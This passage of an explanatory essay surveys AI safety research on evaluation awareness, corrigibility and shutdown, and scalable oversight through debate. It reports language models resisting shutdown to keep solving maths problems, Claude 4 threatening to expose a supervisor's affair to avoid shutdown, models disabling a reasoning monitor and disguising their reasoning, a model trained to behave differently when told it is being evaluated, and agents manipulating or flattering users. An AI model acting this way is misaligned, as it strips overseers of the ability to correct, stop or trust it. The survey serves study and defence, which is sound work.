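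The proxy can also be too strict. According to the same study, robust accuracy levelled off near 90% as researchers trained larger models on more data, partly because some of the altered pictures also fooled people. To score perfectly on those pictures, a classifier would have to disagree with human judges.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes a different complaint. At the benchmark's usual limit of 8/255, the attacks change pictures so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered ones. A company that ran such a detector in front of its classifier might therefore be safer than the classifier's score suggests. This again raises the question of who or what must satisfy the condition, because the benchmark tests only the classifier, while the company cares about the classifier and detector together.

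In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust classifiers categorize pictures as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, with one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. The four classifiers matched a participant's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

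The first of those results sounds worse than it is, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers. Exactly one of them therefore agreed with each person, and the four scores had to average 50%. The result shows only that no classifier was much closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So the classifiers share some of people's judgement, but they can meet the bounded-distance definition fairly well and still sort unfamiliar pictures in ways that most people would reject.

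Croce and colleagues had already called this kind of robustness "necessary but not sufficient". They also found that models with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on pictures that were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded in ways no attacker had chosen. The proxy is therefore worth measuring, but it doesn't cover the whole objective, so a team that relies on it should test separately for the other changes it cares about.

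### How many trials a claim needs

Most safety claims about AI agents don't involve a simple distance that testers can bound, so testers run the system many times and count the failures. If they see none, they still can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

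To support a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

The invented company wanted at most one attempted action in 100,000 to be harmful and go through. Testing that directly would mean confirming that 300,000 actions, a month of the agent's work, were all harmless. At five minutes an action, that would take 25,000 hours. The company could instead test the overseer, which was meant to miss at most 1% of harmful actions. Testers could plant 300 harmful actions and see whether the monitor and the reviewers stop them all. This test needs only a thousandth as many actions, but it relies on the assumptions that at most one attempted action in 1,000 is harmful and that the planted actions resemble the real ones.

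The arithmetic also requires the trials to be independent and to come from the conditions of use. Randomised smoothing easily meets both requirements because the testers generate the noise themselves. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, pA is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which for a σ of 0.5 certifies a radius of about 1.37. An agent's tasks are harder to sample. If testers write 50 scenarios and reword each one 600 times, the resulting 30,000 trials cover little more than 50 situations.

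A failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary requests might be acceptable if nobody is looking for it, but an attacker who finds the request that triggers it can send that request 10,000 times. People who expect attackers need either the worst-case definition of robustness used for image classifiers or a limit on the damage repeated failures can do.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect sample of tasks won't show how a system behaves in ordinary use if it behaves differently because it is being tested. Advanced language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 30,000 trials without a failure are evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

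*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term "evaluation awareness" to a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, who found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts resembling real use. The 2026 paper reports that in at least one later safety assessment, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

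The UK's AI Security Institute, in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), distinguishes two ways researchers measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use. The first is to count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it is in a test. This misses a model that notices the test but doesn't mention it, and the count can rise merely because a model mentions its suspicions more often. The second is to ask the model directly to tell tests from real use. This measures what the model can do when asked, which may be more than it does unprompted. A separate benchmark, *EvalDetectBench* (2026), measures evaluation awareness in leading models.

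The institute also tried to find out how models recognise tests. Its researchers took tasks from records of real use and ran them inside a test environment. If a model still recognises the test, the cues must come from the environment, and better-written tasks won't solve the problem.

### Can behavioural tests tell two systems apart?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that evaluation awareness limits all tests of behaviour. His theorem is narrower than the proofs that no procedure can check every possible program. It assumes that testers see a system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations, and that systems can adjust their behaviour to cues that distinguish testing from use. It also assumes that there are two systems, one safe and one unsafe, that behave identically in every situation the testers see and differently elsewhere. No test based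 on behaviour in those situations can then tell the two apart, however many times the testers repeat it.

The last assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the interesting question is whether such pairs of systems exist. Santos-Grueiro gives two examples.

In one simulation, an agent crosses a grid and must avoid lava. Guardrails always mark the safe path in the test layouts, but they are present only half the time in use. A robust agent avoids the lava either way, while another agent takes shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. From these results, a tester using standard statistics could have been confident that both agents failed less than 0.02% of the time. In use, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.381%.

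The other example is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which Santos-Grueiro trained to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. It did so every time on new questions. When he reworded the announcements, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and the real-use label just once. This switch depended on the exact wording, and a tester who tried a few announcements would soon have noticed something odd.

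Santos-Grueiro reports that about 1,500 examples and a standard training procedure were enough to produce such a switch, and uses this result to answer the objection that ordinary training would never produce one because behaving well everywhere is simpler than behaving well only in tests. But those examples taught the model to switch, so the result shows that a developer or a saboteur could build such a model on purpose. It doesn't show how often one would arise by accident.

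Testers can also try to remove the cues that reveal a test. Santos-Grueiro proves that a system's behaviour in tests and in use can differ only as far as the information available to it distinguishes the two. If the best possible guess about whether it is being tested, using everything the system sees, is right 51% of the time, the probability of any given behaviour can differ by at most two percentage points. This is encouraging for moderate claims. But to guarantee a difference of at most one in 10,000 this way, the best guess could be right no more than 50.005% of the time, and confirming this would take hundreds of millions of comparisons. A model may recognise a test without acting on it, but testers who rely on that need other evidence for it.

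Santos-Grueiro proposes looking inside the system, since two systems that behave identically may still compute their answers differently. He doesn't claim that current interpretability tools can provide a guarantee. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who made a model behave more as it would in use by altering its internal activity during a test. Testers could use this method to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test, provided the alteration suppresses that recognition and doesn't disturb much else.

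Finally, operators can keep checking a system after deployment. The theorem applies to testers who never see the situations in which the two systems differ, and in the lava simulation, five runs after deployment would have exposed the unsafe agent with a probability of about 96%. This works for failures that a company can survive and learn from. If the first failure could be catastrophic, the evidence has to come before deployment, from the system's internals or from limits on what it can do.

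## Corrigibility as one definition with several algorithms measured against it

Research on corrigibility relies more on definitions and proofs than research on image classifiers does. Testers can attack a classifier and count its mistakes, but they can't safely do the same with a highly capable agent that might resist shutdown, because they may not be able to stop it if it fails. Corrigibility researchers therefore state what a corrigible agent must do, then work out which algorithms would produce one and under what assumptions.

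### Four criteria and a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave four criteria that a corrigible agent must meet at a minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
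4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

None of these requirements specifies a method. They are hard to meet because an agent that maximises almost any utility function will score higher on that function if it keeps running. Soares and colleagues considered a failure to produce corrigible agents "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology".

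"Corrigibility" studies a small version of the problem. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility function should meet five requirements. It should make the agent shut down if the programmers press the button, give it no reason to prevent them from pressing it, give it no reason to cause them to press it, let it build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise have it pursue its normal task. These requirements are narrower than the four criteria, since they don't mention repairs and cover deception only when it concerns the button.

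The simplest idea is to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it expects 10 units of utility from its normal work and c units for shutting down on request, and that the programmers are 50% likely to press the button. Deceiving them would lower the utility of its work to 9 but reduce the chance of a press to 10%. The agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c if it is honest and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c if it deceives them, so deception is better whenever c is below 7.75. If it could instead alarm the programmers, again lowering the utility of its work to 9 but raising the chance of a press to 90%, it would do so whenever c is above 10.25.

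Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, too small a reward encourages the agent to prevent shutdown and too large a reward encourages it to cause shutdown. The safe range narrows as the agent loses less by manipulating. When it loses nothing, the only safe reward is c = 10, exactly what the agent expects to get from continuing.

"Corrigibility" also rejects two other ideas. If programmers penalise deception, the agent has a reason to look for kinds of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. If they make the agent uncertain about its utility function, it may still resist the correction that matters. For example, an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction, but doesn't know what produces it, would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. None of the proposals examined in the paper meets all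 five requirements.

### An exact definition

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) turns the criteria into a definition that doesn't depend on how the agent works. Its example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, or it can ignore a request to stop and open a new chat window.

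They describe a shutdown problem as a chain of events:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is the agent's first decision, such as how to conduct the conversation. H is the human's request, where H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is the agent's response. S is what actually happens, where S = 0 means the system and any agents it has created have shut down. U is how good the outcome is for the human, with 0 as neutral. D₂ and S are separate because an agent might try to obey and fail, for example if it had earlier created copies of itself that don't obey.

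The first condition is obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The "do" means that we imagine someone requesting shutdown, whether or not the human would have. The agent must then shut down with certainty, so it can't pass merely by making sure that nobody ever asks.

Obedience is of little use if the human doesn't know when to ask. The second condition is therefore vigilance. Let x be everything the human can observe when deciding, and let U₀ be the utility if the system shut down. The human is vigilant if

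E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] implies H = 0.

A human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever the available information suggests that shutdown would be better than letting the agent continue. A vigilant human may also ask unnecessarily. Someone who always asks is vigilant without knowing anything, but gets no use out of the agent. An agent that explains its plans lets people be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

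An obedient agent with a vigilant user could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The chatbot might persuade a novelist to keep her only manuscript in its memory, so that she would lose the book by switching it off. The third condition, caution, rules this out:

E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient, is cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. An agent is cautious if shutting it down does not, on average, leave the human below the neutral level.

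### Why instructability benefits the user

The proof has two cases. In the first, the human's information suggests that continuing would be worse than shutdown, so a vigilant human asks for shutdown, an obedient agent shuts down, and the human gets U₀. In the second, continuing is expected to be at least as good as U₀. Averaging over both cases gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and caution makes E[U₀] at least 0. The policy is therefore beneficial, which Carey and Everitt define as E[U] ≥ 0.

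This covers most of the original criteria. Obedience requires the agent to assist with shutdown, keep the shutdown mechanism working and make sure any agents it creates shut down too. But it allows some kinds of manipulation. An instructable agent can't deceive people to avoid shutdown, but it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because they would still be better off letting it continue.

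Soares and colleagues also cared about what the agent attempts, while this definition covers only the agent's actions and their consequences. Instructability is therefore easier to test, because testers don't need to look inside the agent. The definition also makes instructability depend on both the agent and the particular human. The same chatbot could be instructable with an attentive engineer but not with a tired one, so a developer can't certify it as instructable without saying who will supervise it.

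### Doing the right thing without obeying

The chatbot could also shut down at the right times without following instructions. Suppose half of users enjoy a conversation and half don't, and that it is worth 1 to those who do, −1 to those who don't, and shutdown is worth 0. A policy that respects and obeys lets users make up their own minds and then does as they ask. Half of them enjoy the conversation and the other half stop it, so the average utility is 1/2, the figure Carey and Everitt give for this policy.

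Another policy manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. With these numbers, its average utility is also 1/2. It disobeys, so it isn't instructable, but it is what Carey and Everitt call shutdown aligned, meaning it shuts down whenever the human's information suggests that shutdown would be better than continuing. A cautious, shutdown-aligned agent is also beneficial, and it doesn't need constant supervision.

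Every instructable policy is shutdown aligned. A weaker form of the reverse holds if the agent is cautious, doesn't always shut down, can reliably bring about shutdown, and is uncertain enough about the human's values. Such an agent can be aligned only by letting the human give an accurate instruction and then following it. This makes it weakly instructable, which means it obeys the requests it receives but might ignore requests that would never arise in practice.

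The two chatbots differ if the users' values change. Suppose the users come to care only about whether the chatbot obeys them. The manipulative policy now gets −1, while shutting down would get 0. Carey and Everitt call such a policy obstructive. A non-obstructive policy does at least as well as shutdown under every change of values and behaviour in a specified set. The idea comes from Alexander Turner, who suggested that non-obstruction was the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems.

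They proved that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. For one direction, imagine an agent that would ignore a request in some rare situation. There could be a human for whom being ignored in that situation is so bad that shutdown would have been better overall, so the agent is obstructive. (The published definition requires a policy to do strictly better than shutdown, but the theorem needs "at least as well", because a policy that always shuts down is obedient, ensures vigilance and does exactly as well as shutdown.)

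The theorem explains why the definition requires certainty. With anything less, for some values, the human loses control when it matters. It doesn't cover caution, though, so an indispensable agent can still be non-obstructive. It also doesn't protect someone who stops paying attention because they changed their mind.

### Four algorithms held to the definition

Carey and Everitt used the definition to compare three earlier algorithms and a new one:

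| Algorithm | What the agent maximises | What it secures if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Its task reward, acting at first as if nobody will ask it to stop | Weak instructability |
| Causal indifference | Its task reward if the request were "continue", plus its shutdown reward if the request were "shut down" | Instructability |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The human's utility, which it has to learn | Shutdown alignment |
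| Constrained optimisation | Any reward, choosing only among instructable policies | Instructability |

Utility indifference compensates the agent for whatever it would lose by shutting down, as c = 10 did in the earlier example. It assumes that an agent acting as if nobody will ask it to stop will still ensure vigilance and still be able to obey later. It also assumes that both possible requests have some chance of occurring and that shutdown never leaves the human below the neutral level. The assumption that the agent will still be able to obey often fails, because an agent that ignores the possibility of shutdown has no reason to maintain the shutdown mechanism or to avoid creating disobedient agents.

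Causal indifference fixes that. The agent prepares for both possible requests but disregards any influence it has over which one it will get, so it has a reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working but no reason to steer the human. Carey and Everitt assume only that some obedient policy exists and that, with a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, the best policies are cautious and ensure vigilance.

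Both kinds of indifference still fail in one of their examples, in which a human is equally likely to prefer shutdown or not and may fail to ask for it if manipulated. Each algorithm manipulates the human and then obeys, which gives an expected utility of −1/4, worse than shutdown. A chatbot might do this by flattering its users. Flattery makes users less likely to leave, and indifference removes that reason to flatter them. But flattery may also make conversations longer and more frequent, which the chatbot's training rewards, and indifference doesn't remove that reason. The human ends up less able to ask for shutdown, although the agent never had an incentive to avoid the request.

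In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent shares the human's utility function but has to learn what it is from the human's behaviour. The agent therefore treats a shutdown request as evidence that shutdown is best. Carey and Everitt proved that the agent is shutdown aligned if it can infer the human's values from its observations, knows what the human sees and controls its own shutdown, and if the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily. Earlier researchers had shown that such an agent may ignore a human who isn't fully rational, or act on mistaken initial beliefs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studied how private information changes the incentive to accept shutdown, and pointed out that avoiding shutdown to maximise a modelled payoff may be worrying if the model leaves out some of what the human wants.

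In another example from Carey and Everitt, an agent can lose utility because it has mistaken beliefs about its operator. The operator wants one of three actions, and the agent can manipulate the operator's report of which one. If the agent knows exactly how the manipulation distorts the report, it can undo the distortion and get slightly more than 2/3 of a unit of utility. If it is wrong about the operator, it gets −2/3. It would get 2/3 either way by letting the operator report honestly and doing as asked, but it manipulates the report because it expects to do slightly better.

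Constrained optimisation avoids these failures. The agent can maximise any reward, but only with policies that are obedient, are cautious and ensure vigilance. If any such policy exists, the algorithm returns one. The proof is immediate because the constraints are the same conditions that define corrigibility.

### The human utility function

To apply these constraints, the agent has to know which policies are cautious and ensure vigilance, and both conditions refer to U, the human's true utility. People want corrigible agents largely because nobody can write U down correctly. If developers could, they could build an agent that maximised U and would have much less need to correct it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an algorithm which takes the human's utility function as an input isn't a satisfactory solution.

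The new algorithm is therefore closer to a restatement of the objective than to a method for achieving it. It is still useful because it gives partial methods a common target. Carey and Everitt suggest several that don't need the whole of U. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits before the human decides, or interpretability tools could detect lies. For caution, developers could penalise large or irreversible effects, most of which people would want to avoid whatever their exact values.

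Each of these is only an approximation, but the theorem on non-obstruction requires vigilance with probability one. If a human is vigilant 99% of the time, the amount of safety that remains depends on what happens in the other 1%, which the definition doesn't specify.

Obedience doesn't refer to U, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and pointless if it has already passed its work to other agents. Ideally, the system would stop influencing the world and hand back control responsibly, but the word "responsibly" brings human values back into the definition.

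### Five ranked values

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proved that an agent maximising a single reward can't meet all five formal requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down, rewrite its own reward, or reach catastrophic states that are wrongly rewarded as good.

The proposed solution has five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Each has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that a gain on a lower score can't make up for a failure on a higher one. For truthfulness, the condition is

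α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

where α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights for truth, reversibility and the task, and B is the largest possible task utility. With weights of 6, 5 and 1, and B equal to 1, a lie costs 12 because it moves the truth score from +1 to −1. It can gain at most 5 on reversibility and 2 on the task, so it never pays.

Nayebi proved that, in a single round, the best policy under such weights meets the requirements, leaving aside the one about successor agents. This policy has a large safety tax because the first score rewards the agent only for waiting for approval, so it asks before every action, as in the earlier invented example that needed more than a hundred reviewers. The truth score also doesn't make the agent informative, because it covers only what the agent says, so an agent that says nothing gets full marks.

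Nayebi also proved that a corrigible agent can do net harm and that a beneficial agent can be incorrigible. This is consistent with the result that instructability implies benefit, because Carey and Everitt include vigilance and caution in their definition of instructability and make the agent responsible for ensuring vigilance. Nayebi leaves both conditions out of the definition of corrigibility and assumes them when proving that the five scores benefit the human. Nayebi's result answers the formal problem of 2015, but leaves open how people would know when to refuse approval.

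A second theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds, to agents that create other agents, and to scores that the agent has learned imperfectly. It requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is roughly the sum of the weights and γ, the discount factor, is how much the agent values the next round compared with this one. The third margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of M, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a low discount factor hardly plans ahead, and planning ahead gives agents their reason to resist shutdown.

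### A goal that accepts updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) changes the agent's goal instead of adding safeguards around it. It defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if updates sent through a designated channel could not change that goal.

The transformation first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to use resources to prevent them. It then scores every action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Finally, it makes the agent care only about the score of its current action, which it receives before the action takes effect.

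Suppose an agent can walk straight to a target or make a detour to a button that disables shutdown requests. The numbers are invented:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Make the detour, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Walk straight, accept shutdown | 2 | 11 |
| Make the detour, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

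Under the original goal, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its developers forbade refusal, it would take the detour. After the transformation, it walks straight and accepts shutdown. The agent doesn't need access to the human's utility function, and Hudson proved that it loses no performance as long as nobody requests an update.

Hudson claims to meet four of the five requirements set by Soares and colleagues, and covers the fifth, about successors, with an extension that assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents. But the definition protects only designated channels, so the agent could resist if the programmers tried to cut the power and hadn't designated that as a channel. The definition also doesn't require the agent to keep its overseers informed or to make shutdown harmless. Hudson leaves both to the original goal, which might be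 wrong. Even if the flattering chatbot could refuse every update without penalty, it would still flatter, because flattery serves its original goal.

Hudson tested the transformation in two small simulated worlds. In the first, the agent has to cross two tiles to reach a target. Each tile shuts the agent down with 90% probability unless it first presses a button. Only one tile is a designated channel, so the agent is meant to accept shutdown from that tile and disable the other. With both tiles active, transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, about as often as the 90% probability allows. Agents with standard training did so in 6% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse never accepted a shutdown, and they disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs.

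Another group received 128 points for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the target, yet accepted shutdown in only 9% of runs. Accepting whenever possible would have earned the most points, so these agents had not learned to maximise their rewards. All the agents had first practised refusing shutdown. The experiment therefore shows that the transformation was easier to learn in this set-up, but not that the alternatives fail when fully trained.

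In the second world, agents collected fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update. With plenty of fruit, transformed agents accepted an update in 98% of runs and agents with a large reward for accepting did so in 96%. With little fruit, the figures were 95% and 74%. Agents that couldn't refuse an update learned to avoid triggering one. They picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruit per run, compared with about 5 of each of the other kinds.

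In the third experiment, three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) each attempted 64 coding problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating, while a fourth model monitored their reasoning. When the models were instructed to pass without being caught and told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With a prompt that described the transformed goal instead, they did so 1% of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, although Kimi-K2.5 made nearly all of the original attempts.

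However, the second prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling" it. The fall from 73% to 1% may therefore show only that the models followed an explicit instruction. Hudson didn't compare this prompt with one that simply told them to leave the monitor alone. Hudson suggests training a model on a transformed goal as a further test.

### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

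The philosopher Elliott Thornley set a narrower problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises it as requiring an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses essentially the same three conditions. These conditions do not cover repairs, successor agents or deception unrelated to the button.

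One of Thornley's theorems shows why ordinary agents fail. According to the theorem, an agent that can affect whether someone presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it plans by working backwards from future choices, and that it doesn't care about interfering with the button in itself.

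The theorem requires the agent to have a preference one way or the other, so Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Suppose an agent will run for either one day or two, and gets 4 units of utility on each day. Resisting shutdown lowers its total utility by 1 unit, but reduces the chance of shutdown after the first day from 50% to 10%. An ordinary agent expects 6 units if it doesn't resist and 6.6 if it does, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares only trajectories of the same length. Resistance reduces its utility from 4 to 3 if it runs for one day and from 8 to 7 if it runs for two, so it doesn't resist.

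This is more robust than indifference, which requires the reward for shutdown to match exactly what the agent expects from continuing. But Hudson, who offers a rival method, objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. It gives two-day trajectories the same weight whether the second day is likely or almost impossible. Hudson argues that this can reduce performance and does not ensure corrigibility.

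Thorstad thinks Thornley's problem may be too broad. If the worry is existential catastrophe, an agent has to accept shutdown only when its actions would otherwise lead to one. He also drops the rule against causing shutdown, because people might well want an agent to encourage shutdown if it was about to do something catastrophic. He suggests some natural solutions reject Thornley's assumption about interference. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent might also prefer to keep working, yet prefer to stop if someone asks.

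In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) drop the rule against causing shutdown and propose building AI whose goal is to shut down. If such a system escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. Soares and colleagues had objected that an agent with this goal might threaten people or cause damage to get them to switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the problem isn't so serious. Even if they are right, their proposal solves a different problem, because people would lose the use of an agent whenever it could reach its own off switch.

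### Shutdown tests on language models

An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which Thorstad describes, gives some evidence of whether the problem arises in practice with current models. Thirteen models solved a series of maths problems by running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the researchers told them that the next use of the command would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

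An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time even when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when this stronger instruction also explained that complying meant continuing to run the command.

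Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophic cases. Most of the difficulty came from one model, the task involved no serious harm, and the models had been told to finish it with no indication that shutdown took priority. A model may therefore have resisted shutdown because it misunderstood which instruction mattered. Still, a shutdown mechanism is poor if it works only when the request is worded exactly right, because someone dealing with an emergency may not word it carefully.

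The maths experiment also tests only obedience. The researchers issued the shutdown warning themselves, so the models could not influence a human's decision to stop them. Anthropic's Claude 4 could do so in another experiment that Thorstad describes. After reading fictional emails, it threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Vigilance rules out this kind of manipulation, but a threat is easy to notice. A better test of vigilance would give an overseer only what the model chose to report about its work, then measure how often she asked for shutdown when she should have.

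## Human oversight of more capable systems and the competing ways to achieve it

Debate and competing methods are all meant to help people oversee more capable systems, but researchers can compare them only by measuring the same thing for each.

### A common yardstick

The basic measure of oversight is how often a weaker judge reaches the right verdict on a stronger system's work. Researchers also need to know how much of the judge's time this takes, how much it reduces the system's performance, and how accuracy changes as the capability gap widens. The invented company's rule that its overseer may miss at most 1% of harmful actions sets a target for accuracy.

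Accuracy can mislead. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time, yet catches none of the 30 mistakes. A judge who recognises 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones has the same accuracy and is far more useful. Researchers can separate the two with a score called macro-F1. For each kind of verdict,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

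where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and R is the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average for the verdicts "right" and "wrong". The first judge scores 41% and the second 67%.

Any score also needs a baseline. One baseline is the judge working alone, and another is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer. A third, which takes almost no effort, is to skip the judging and accept the best adviser's answer.

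### How success falls as the gap widens

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between an overseer and the more capable system it oversees with Elo ratings, the chess rating system. If two players' ratings differ by G points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(G/400)), which is 24% for a gap of 200 and 9% for a gap of 400.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and studies it in four games: Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify hidden enemies; Debate; Backdoor Code, in which the overseer looks for a vulnerability the other side has hidden in a program; and Wargames. A game may favour one side, so a gap of 400 Elo points in general capability can mean a larger or smaller gap within a particular game.

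Engels and colleagues calculated how well nested oversight would work, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a general gap of 400 points, the success rate was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

Nesting helps only if the game favours the overseer. Smaller steps are easier, but each one is another chance to fail. If the game gives the overseer no advantage, one step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed only 6% of the time. If the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%.

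Debate did best by a wide margin, but with a success rate of 51.7%, oversight still fails almost half the time. The figures come from curves fitted to game results, not from real chains of models overseeing one another.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

The case for debate rests on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge can't repeat the calculation, but she can ask both debaters for the result halfway through. If they agree, the mistake comes later, and if they disagree, it comes earlier. About 20 such questions narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check herself.

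This works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. In an obfuscated argument, he knows that the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong. For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false. If the rules require the honest debater to name it, he has to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

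Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose a part and argue that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

In the example, the estimator knows that one range contains a factor but not which one, so he gives each claim a probability of 99.9999%. Together, his estimates allow for one false claim among the million, so they don't support the conclusion that the number is prime. The prover has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. She doesn't know where the factor is either, and for every other range his estimate is off by only one in a million, too little for a judge to detect.

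The estimator could do the same to an honest prover. Even if the number is prime, the estimator can answer 99.9999% to every claim, and the prover would have to prove that each deserves 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume stability, which means roughly that a true claim has some supporting argument whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Honest debaters can then win with about as much computing power as dishonest ones, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) summarise the result in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. For prime numbers, the honest prover could avoid the problem by using a known short proof of primality. It is much less clear that a research plan or a business strategy has a stable argument behind it.

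### A safety case based on debate

Even if debate produces accurate verdicts, developers still need an argument that a system trained with it is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developers would use debate to train the agent to be honest. The safety case makes four main claims:

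1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate some errors.

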